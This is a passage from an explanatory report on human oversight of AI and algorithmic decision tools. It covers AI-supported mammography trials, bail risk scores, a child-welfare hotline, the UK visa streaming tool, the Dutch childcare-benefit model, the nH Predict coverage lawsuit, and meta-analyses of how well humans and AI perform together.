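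Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. It therefore rises when radiologists find more cancers at screening, even if the number of interval cancers does not fall. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

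The two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Many of the extra 65 may be cancers that doctors would otherwise have found in a later round. Some may never have gone on to cause harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring, because most of the additional ones were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the number of lowest-grade early cancers did not rise. The next screening round will be a better test, because fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group if AI found them early.

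### What sorting did by itself

MASAI can't isolate the effect of sorting, because the AI group's radiologists also had the marks, the scores and the instruction about the top 1%. Moving most exams from two readers to one would normally mean missing some cancers. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. The marks and scores probably more than made up for this, but a hospital that copied only the sorting shouldn't expect the same result.

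The MASAI researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew an exam was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. This shift in thresholds was deliberate, unlike the one Benk and Miller found when people received recommendations. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the team is now running the software on the other group's exams. Comparing how radiologists judged low-score exams with and without seeing the score should show whether the researchers' expectation was right.

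Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the software put 490 exams in its highest-risk category. Despite their instructions, the radiologists recalled only 189 of those women (39%). Of the women recalled, 136 had cancer, accounting for more than half of all the cancers found in the AI group.

The radiologists' reliance on the software may have grown during the trial. AI-supported screening was finding 20% more cancers after 80,000 women had joined and 29% more by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have come to trust the software as follow-up tests confirmed its warnings, though chance could also explain the change. That trust could also make radiologists hurry through exams with low scores. Lång and colleagues warned that over-reliance might develop over time, and the trial recruited for only 20 months.

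### Exams that nobody reads in Spain

Lång and colleagues report that 30,464 of the first 40,000 women in MASAI's AI group had scores from 1 to 7. Radiologists found six cancers among them, about one in 5,000. Leaving those exams unread would cut the group's readings by roughly two-thirds.

The AITIC trial in Córdoba tested that strategy on 31,301 women aged 50 to 71. In its AI strategy, exams with scores from 1 to 7 counted as normal without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast* (2026), published in Nature Medicine in March, reports that this reduced the number of readings by 63.6%. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast* gives the underlying counts:

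| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams left unread | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Detection and recall both rose by about 15%. The researchers had set a 5% limit on any increase in recall, so the AI strategy failed that part of the test. It recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, which is about six extra false alarms for each extra cancer. That is a good exchange by the US estimate that Fan and colleagues used, which treats finding one cancer as worth 162 needless recalls. But detection of early cancers confined to the milk ducts or lobules rose much more (35%) than detection of invasive ones (10%), and some of the early cancers might never have become dangerous.

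AITIC did not divide women into two groups. It used a paired design, in which every exam went through both strategies, so each woman served as her own comparison. This makes it possible to trace every cancer that either strategy missed. Together they found 252:

- Both strategies found 174.
- Only the AI strategy found 54.
- Only standard reading found 24. Of these, 11 were in exams the AI strategy left unread, and radiologists using AI saw the other 13 exams but did not detect the cancer.

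ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with Transpara to 54 missed without it. The fair comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

Leaving the low-score exams unread lost 11 cancers, while AI support on the remaining exams gained 41 overall. A programme could keep that support and also have two radiologists read the low-score exams, but finding the 11 cancers would take almost 40,000 readings, or about 3,600 per cancer, compared with about 320 in standard screening. These cancers were also hard to see, since in about ten of the 11 cases only one of the two standard readers had noticed anything.

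Nine of the 11 cancers in unread exams were in women who had tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image. Based on the workload figures for each type of exam, about 10,800 ordinary mammograms went unread and two of them contained cancers, roughly one in 5,000, which is similar to the rate in Sweden. About 9,100 tomosynthesis exams went unread and contained the other nine, roughly one in 1,000. These numbers are small, but a clinic that uses tomosynthesis shouldn't rely on the average for both types of exam. The increases in detection and recall came almost entirely from ordinary mammograms.

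### What the paired design leaves untested

In AITIC, standard double reading ran in parallel with the AI strategy, so no woman depended on the software's all-clear. Two radiologists read all 19,917 exams that the AI strategy would have left unread, and they found the 11 cancers. Because of this safeguard, the trial couldn't measure an interval cancer rate for each strategy. If standard reading finds a tumour that the software passed as normal, doctors treat it, so it can't become the interval cancer it might have been under the AI strategy alone.

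The trial also leaves out cancers that both strategies missed. Researchers could later count the interval cancers among women with low scores, but the published results don't include that count. AITIC therefore gives a good estimate of how many cancers standard reading would catch among the unread exams, but not of how many cancers those exams contain.

The trial also excluded women with symptoms or breast implants. In MASAI, about a quarter of recalls among women with scores from 1 to 9 (114 of 440) were based on symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A radiologist who reads every exam can act on such a report even if the image looks normal. A programme that left low-score exams unread would need someone else to act on reported symptoms. Esperanza Elías-Cabot, who led AITIC, and her colleagues name other safeguards in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast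 cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, including automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software after it goes on sale.

ScreenPoint Medical says that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use. US rules also forbid triage software from taking scans off a radiologist's list. Gommers told ecancer that the Swedish results do not support replacing professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist still read each exam.

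### The same cutoff in different places

ScreenPoint Medical calibrates Transpara so that about a tenth of exams get each score, which should put 70% between 1 and 7. The actual share was 76% in Sweden and 64% in Spain. The two countries differed in the women's ages and the X-ray machines used, among other things. A rule that let software settle exams with scores of 7 or below would therefore leave quite different shares of women without a human reader in the two countries.

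Small changes to a threshold can also have large effects. A Danish team led by Elhakim simulated AI as the second reader on 257,671 exams, using two thresholds on Transpara's scale. At 9.57, the programme would have recalled 3.36% of women and found 5.53 cancers per 1,000. At 9.71, it would have recalled 2.71% and found 5.13. Raising the threshold by 0.14 would have meant about 1,700 fewer recalls and about 100 fewer cancers found.

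In the GEMINI study, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple*, compared 17 ways of using another program, Mia, on the exams of 10,889 women in Aberdeen. All the women had standard double reading. In the live part of the study, radiologists took another look at 1,345 exams that the software would have recalled and the first readers had not. They recalled 55 of those women and found 11 more cancers. The researchers simulated the other arrangements, four of which appear here alongside the live one:

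| Use of AI | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review of exams that only AI would recall (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Second reader when AI and the first reader both see nothing wrong | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Second reader whenever AI and the first reader agree | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| First two arrangements combined | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |
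| The same combination with stricter thresholds | +8.5% to +9.4% | −2.9% to −5.6% | −33% to −36% |

No row is best on every measure. The stricter thresholds in the last row would reduce recalls and readings further but miss one or two of the 11 extra cancers. The saving in the fourth row is based on one radiologist doing each extra review, and it falls to 19% if three do.

GEMINI also shows how a threshold can drift. At the setting used in the live part, Mia recalled 14.6% of exams, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. The vendor had advised recalibration, but the team lacked the time and approvals. Mia could not assess about 10% of exams because they fell outside its intended use, and a coding error kept another 4,992 from reaching it. The simulations also assume that radiologists read as well when their workload changes.

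Pooling many studies hides choices about how AI is used. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies, mostly simulations on past images, covering about a million exams. Using AI for triage left cancer detection about the same, reduced recalls by 11% and cut initial readings by 44% to 70%. When AI replaced a second reader, the effect on recalls varied so much that the average is of little use. Sossavi and colleagues attribute this variation to differences in thresholds and in how disagreements were settled.

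In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about accuracy from 26 studies. On average, the software had an 89% chance of scoring a randomly chosen exam with cancer above one without. In a new programme, that figure could plausibly be between 73% and 96%, so they recommend testing the software locally before using it. They see a role for AI in triage and second reading, but not as an autonomous replacement. Their search ended in 2025, before AITIC and the final MASAI results appeared.

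### Bail scores in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether a risk score improved judges' decisions about people who had just been arrested. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal record to rate, from one to six, the risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime. It adds a warning if the risk of violence is raised. The judge also gets a recommendation. Judges mainly chose between a signature bond, which releases people on their written promise to return, and cash bail, which people must pay to get out.

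In a randomised trial, a judge received an algorithm's risk assessment of the arrested person in some cases but not in others. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, analysed 1,891 cases and found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did next. There were hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. The average effect can be close to zero even when decisions shift in this way, because ten people moved to cash bail would cancel out ten moved to release.

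It is harder to tell whether the decisions were right. If the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way around part of this problem. These invented figures show how it works for two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
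|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature bond | 700 | 680 |
| Released and stayed out of trouble | 560 | 550 |
| Released and got into trouble | 140 | 130 |

People were assigned to the groups at random, so about the same number in each would have stayed out of trouble if released. With the score, the judge released ten fewer of these people, and so must have set needless cash bail for ten more. The judge also released ten fewer people who went on to cause trouble, so the total number of mistakes was unchanged, even though nobody knows how many needless bail decisions either group had.

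Using this method on the real cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. They also estimated what would have happened if the recommendation had decided every case. This estimate is less certain, and could only be given as a range, because the recommendation would have released some people for whom the judge set cash bail, and how they would have behaved on release is unknown. In general, the recommendation alone did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the score. It would have set unnecessary cash bail more often, particularly for non-white people.

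These findings show that giving a judge a score can leave decisions about as accurate as before. They come from one county and one simple formula, so a better model might still improve decisions.

### Why screening gained more than bail

Some of the difference comes from what the software added. A mark on a mammogram can point to a tumour the radiologist overlooked, whereas the bail score mostly summarises facts already in the file. A mark is also easier to check than a prediction. Screening in Europe also used two readers, so MASAI could drop thousands of readings and still have a radiologist look at every exam. A bail hearing has only one judge, and the score takes over none of the judge's work.

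Mistakes are also easier to detect in screening than in judges' decisions about whether to release someone. Reading an image twice doesn't change whether the woman has cancer, so AITIC could apply both strategies to the same exam, and a biopsy can settle most disagreements. A judge can't both release and detain the same person. Even for people who are released, a new arrest is an imperfect measure of crime because it depends partly on where police look.

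People also disagree more about what a bail decision should achieve. A missed cancer and a needless recall both harm the woman invited for screening, so she has reason to want a sensible balance between them. In a bail case, needless detention harms the arrested person, while a mistaken release may harm someone else. Someone who thought preventing one crime was worth many needless detentions might prefer a harsh score to a more accurate judge. Choosing a threshold for bail requires deciding how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime, which a research trial can't determine.

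The Dane County score was only advisory. A county could go further and let software settle low-risk cases, as AITIC did, by releasing those people without a hearing. The software's mistakes would be easier to find than mistakes in mammograms that no radiologist read, because a missed court date is recorded within weeks. If software could also order detention, people detained needlessly would have no way to show that they would have returned to court.

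## Records of deployed systems and disputes over them

Trials compare two ways of working, usually for a year or two. Records of systems in ordinary use can cover more years and more people, but seldom include a comparable group that worked without the software. Mammography has one of the longest records, because US clinics began using software in the late 1990s to mark suspicious spots.

### Early software for reading mammograms

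The FDA approved the first program for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, later paid clinics extra for using such software, and by 2012 most American mammograms went through it. The software only directed radiologists' attention. They were supposed to read the images first, then turn on the marks and look again.

Early reading tests found that radiologists caught more cancers when software marked suspicious areas on mammograms, but also recalled more healthy women. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) reports a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that earlier readers had passed as normal. Thirty-one were from women later found to have cancer. With the software's marks, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, and recalled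 healthy women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%. The software had marked something on 73 of the 89 healthy women's exams.

About a quarter of those mammograms came from women with cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Among 1,000 women, six of them with cancer, the same changes would mean 0.6 more cancers found and 69 more healthy women recalled, or about 117 needless recalls for each extra cancer found.

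Results from clinics were worse. Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied about 429,000 mammograms from 43 US centres. At the seven that introduced the software, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%, with no clear increase in cancers found. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues compared about 500,000 digital mammograms read with the software to 130,000 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a 2019 review, cites research in which the software increased recalls and the detection of very early cancers of doubtful importance but reduced the detection of invasive ones.

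The marks probably influenced radiologists' decisions. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* found that readers were more likely to recall women whose exams had marks, and that larger marks made recall more likely even when the woman was healthy. Some of this may be due to the images themselves, since a feature that the software marks may also look suspicious to a person.

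Modern programs raise far fewer false alarms, so this history doesn't predict how they will perform. But it shows that software can change who gets called back for tests without recommending anything, and that a gain in a reading test can disappear in clinics. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, still expected the software to become increasingly important, although its effectiveness was already being debated.

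### Judges who depart from the score

Judges who receive risk scores often ignore them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews studies of bail scores that reformers expected to cut the number of people in jail. Some studies found no effect, and others found a smaller reduction than reformers had hoped. A major reason was that judges differed widely in how often they followed the scores.

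These departures can also add to inequality. In Kentucky, the gap between black and white defendants grew after judges began receiving scores. Judges in counties with larger white populations followed the scores more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was black. An auditor who checked only whether the score treated both groups alike would have missed these differences.

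Judges may also accept some kinds of error more readily than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study from Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. Banning overrides would therefore lose the improvements these judges make, but encouraging all judges to override would probably lead to more mistakes.

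### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether the county should investigate a caller's report of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, software has scored most reports from 1 to 20 to help them, using county records on the family. If the score for the predicted risk that the county will remove a child from home is 18 or higher, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory". The worker can still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

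During part of the period De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, a fault gave the model wrong data, often a zero where the family had a history. As a result, workers sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors into real reports of child abuse, but since the fault had already occurred, they later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

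The workers did respond to the software. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards 71%. But they didn't follow it blindly:

- They investigated 66% of all reports that the screen called mandatory, and 57% of those that it called mandatory by mistake.
- Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest.
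- When they investigated the underrated reports in that range, the county offered services to more than half of the families, compared with 15% for the others.

These results are evidence against simple automation bias. The workers were much better at spotting scores that were too low than ones that were too high. They overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory flags, only somewhat more than the 34% they overrode among all mandatory flags. Below the highest scores, they showed little sign of noticing when a score exaggerated the risk. A corrected score is still only the model's estimate, so it can't show which children were in danger.

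De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers caught errors partly because they had other information. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were not. A radiologist who sees only the image the software analysed has no such extra information, and neither did the reviewer who confirmed Google's flag on a father's medical photos. The workers had also learned the job before the software arrived, so those hired later might be less likely to notice mistakes.

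The software displayed a score without explaining it. If it had also listed the data behind the score, workers might have noticed the fault, because they would have seen a zero where there should have been a long history. They might also have missed it if they had trusted the list and stopped opening the full records.

### Whether doctors lose skill

People who regularly use AI may become worse at working without it. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose clinics introduced software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. The study covered only colonoscopies done without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

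The clinics didn't randomly assign patients to colonoscopies without AI, and the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. In an extreme case, if doctors saved the software for patients they thought likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have fewer growths and the doctors' skill would appear to decline. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients but couldn't account for all of them.

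A later trial in Norway did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
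| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but they neither kept that gain nor lost their original skill.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the data are consistent with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. That range excludes a decline as large as the main Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors used it on some patients and not others. If switching back and forth makes people less attentive without AI, the effect would have appeared only in the Polish study.

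### What a low override rate can hide

Judges and hotline workers often overrode the software, but many organisations report that their staff rarely do. A low override rate is ambiguous, as the three invented offices in this table illustrate. Reviewers at each office change 100 of 10,000 outputs, or 1%.

| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
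| Accurate software, attentive reviewer | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Poor software, inattentive reviewer | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 920 |
| Accurate software, reviewer with poor judgment | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |

An inspector who knew only the override rate couldn't tell these offices apart. The inspector could ask another qualified person to judge a sample of cases without seeing the software's output, or test whether the reviewers catch planted errors. Records of how long each review took would also help, because reviewers who spend five seconds on a file that takes ten minutes to read aren't reading it, even if the software is good.

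Staff may also go along with the software because overriding it takes extra steps or puts them at risk. At the hotline, overriding a mandatory flag required a supervisor's approval. In other workplaces, employees might risk missing a performance target by overriding the software. In those conditions, an override rate measures how staff behave under the rules, not what they think of the output.

A high rate is ambiguous too. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that following a score is different from trusting it. A hotline worker may believe that a family's long-term risk is high but see no point in investigating because a colleague visited last week.

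### Cases that nobody examined

To find out whether reviewers were right, an organisation needs to know how cases turned out, but it often learns this for only some of them. The hotline's workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the software's introduction. Before the change, 37% of the families they investigated received services or already had an open case, compared with 44% afterwards. This suggests that the workers became more accurate at choosing which reports to investigate.

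Nobody knows how many children were in danger among the other 55%. If the county hears nothing more about a family, the child may be safe, or may be suffering abuse that nobody has reported again. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases get a known outcome. The Dane County bail study had the same problem. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, but a wrongly refused visa or benefit may leave no evidence of the mistake unless the person appeals.

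The gap matters even more when an organisation uses past decisions to set up its software. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for visas from each of two countries, and 50 from each group submit false documents. Officers closely examine 800 applications from the first country and 200 from the second, and find 40 and 10 false ones. In the records, the first country's applicants appear four times as likely to submit false documents. Software that relies on those records would send officers to examine even more applications from that country, and they would find more false documents there.

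### The UK's visa streaming tool

Campaigners accused the UK's Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, of creating a loop of this kind. From 2015, the ministry used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red by risk. Nationality was one of the factors, and the Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities it considered higher-risk. Officers examined red applications more closely than green ones.

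The Home Office argued that the tool only helped allocate applications and that an officer made each decision. The UK's immigration inspector had warned in 2017 that the tool could come to determine decisions in practice. An officer who opens a file marked red expects to find a problem, and an officer with a daily quota has little time to look for problems in a file marked green.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with help from Foxglove, which campaigns on technology and the law. They argued that the tool discriminated by race, and that refusals of people from certain countries helped put those countries on the list, which led to more refusals. UK equality law lets ministers authorise some differences in treatment by nationality in immigration decisions, so using nationality was not automatically illegal.

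In August 2020, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool and redesign the process. It said it would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, but did not accept the campaigners' allegations. It is therefore established that the ratings existed and that nationality was used, but no court decided whether the tool was unlawful or how many applicants it harmed.

Officers who ignored accurate ratings would still refuse red applications more often than others, so a higher refusal rate wouldn't show whether the ratings influenced decisions. As with credit scores, measuring that influence would have required withholding the ratings from officers in randomly chosen cases.

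### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

The Dutch tax administration pays a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare. Official investigations found that, from 2013, it used a model trained on past cases to give each application a risk score, and that staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores. For several years, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

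According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the employee who reviewed an application did not know why the model had given it a high score. If the reason was a missing invoice, for example, the employee had to discover that before asking for the invoice. This made it hard to dispute the score, even though it did not come with a recommended decision.

The administration could stop parents' payments and demand back a full year's benefit, or several years', over a small error such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials also denied a normal repayment plan to parents they judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, many went into debt, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

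The tax administration argued that the model only selected applications and that staff assessed them. It also said that nationality was relevant because foreign parents must be living in the country lawfully to qualify. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this second argument in 2020, since the administration could have checked residence without using nationality to score risk. The authority found the model's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

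The model was only one cause of the scandal. Many parents came under suspicion in other ways, for example when officials investigated everyone who used a particular childcare agency. The demands for full repayment came from the administration's strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Under a milder rule, a mistaken flag might have led only to an afternoon of paperwork. Because the penalty was so harsh, and a determined reviewer could find a small error in many honest applications, being selected for review was itself dangerous for parents.

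### Predictions for nursing-home stays

The US dispute over nH Predict concerns when an insurer stops paying for a patient's care. The program belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. NaviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, says the program uses a database of about six million patients to estimate how long a new patient will need care.

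UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the company's version of the process for patients in nursing facilities:

1. NH Predict estimates the length of the stay, how much the patient will recover and where similar patients went afterwards.
2. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses this to help plan the discharge and choose a date for reviewing whether the patient still needs the facility.
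3. On that date, the coordinator either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a doctor. Coordinators can't deny care.
4. The doctor applies Medicare's rules to the patient's records, without relying on nH Predict, and decides whether coverage should end.

In a statement for the KFF Health News article *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, naviHealth said that its predictive software doesn't make coverage decisions and that the predictions "are estimates only". The article noted that naviHealth's website promoted potential savings for insurers.

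Even by the company's account, the prediction can affect when a patient risks losing coverage. A doctor normally ends coverage only after a coordinator refers the case, and coordinators use the prediction to help choose the review date. A patient predicted to stay 16 days may therefore be reviewed earlier than an equally ill patient predicted to stay 30. The company replies that coordinators set the dates using their clinical judgment and that Medicare requires regular assessments in any case.

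Reporters at STAT, a health news outlet, described much stronger pressure. They found that naviHealth told its staff to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's "Denied by AI" series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). According to an article in the AI Incident Database, staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, and one former employee said she had lost her job partly because she missed it.

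For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 3% is about 12 hours and 1% is about four. If the target applied to each patient, a coordinator had almost no room for clinical judgment. If it applied to the average across a coordinator's patients, one person could stay an extra week, but others would have to leave early to offset it.

The prediction of 16.6 days comes from the case of a patient named Walter, whose insurer, Security Health Plan, used naviHealth. Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, obtained her records. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth doctor cited the prediction when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. This conflicts with the account that doctors decide without the program, but it is a single case, and her insurer is not the one in the lawsuit.

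### More denials, but an uncertain cause

In *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticised UnitedHealth. A document published by the North Dakota Legislature (2025) quotes the report's main figures, which show that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, and that its denial rate for nursing homes rose ninefold.

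This increase is well documented, but its cause is less clear because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict at the same time, in July 2019. The predictions, naviHealth's stricter reviewers, its staff targets or a combination of these could have caused it. Comparing naviHealth's decisions for insurers that used the program with its decisions for any that didn't would help separate these causes.

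Later figures don't isolate the program's effect either. The US health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, examined requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. NaviHealth handled half of them and denied 14%, compared with 12% for all 19 insurers in the review. But UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023. If so, naviHealth's reviewers made these denials without the program.

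Patients appealed 18% of the denials in that review, and insurers reversed 95% of those, or about 17% of all denials. The reversed denials were wrong or lacked evidence that the patient later supplied. The other 82% went unchallenged, as most decisions to remove social media posts do, so the true share of such denials could be far higher.

Potter explains that the lawsuit's best-known claim, that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", refers to the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which can't establish an error rate for the other 9,980. The figure also measures how often final denials were reversed, not how accurate the predicted stays were.

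### Where the lawsuit stands

The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other patients or their families sued the company in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors. They also allege that when patients won an appeal, it quickly issued another denial.

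The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the patients' seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealthcare's policies had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care. At that stage, the court had to assume the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the company had done what the patients allege. State laws that require a doctor to make denials wouldn't resolve this dispute, because the company says a doctor did make them.

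UnitedHealth Group's account of the program has become more detailed. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, the company denied any use of nH Predict in July 2024, though it may have meant only that the tool wasn't used for coverage decisions. By February 2026, the company was describing how coordinators use nH Predict to plan discharges and set review dates. It also told the court that naviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 doctors who can deny coverage. The number of cases each doctor reviews in a day would be more useful than these staff counts, since a doctor with two minutes per case would have to rely on somebody else's summary.

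Potter reports that patients are suing the insurer Cigna over a system that allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second. If that is true, a doctor formally made every denial but could not have read the files. Humana, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over its own use of nH Predict.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the nH Predict program works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how much money the company expected to save (*Order*, 2026). The company doesn't have to disclose the source code. The court did not rule on whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

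The patients and UnitedHealth were still arguing over the company's defences in August. The patients want compensation for premiums they say were too high for the service they received. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that UnitedHealth waited too long to raise the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars customers from suing over prices that a regulator has accepted.

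In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of other policyholders. The case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. Before then, UnitedHealth must produce records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators. Those records could show whether coordinators risked their jobs by keeping patients in care beyond the predicted date.

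## Comparisons of people, AI and both as AI improves

UnitedHealth's defence is that a doctor makes every decision to end coverage. To find out whether the doctor also makes those decisions more accurate, researchers have to score the doctor alone, the AI alone, and the doctor using the AI on the same cases.

### When adding a person helps

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, AI and both together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

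People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so always accepting its answer would have been more accurate. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI.

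In more than 95% of the systems, the person had the final say. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, review becomes less useful as AI improves, even if reviewers remain just as skilled and careful.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team's October 2026 update, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody noticed.

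### Doctors who reject correct suggestions

Recent trials in diagnosis show a similar pattern. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, access to a language model barely changed their scores (76% with it, 74% without). The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

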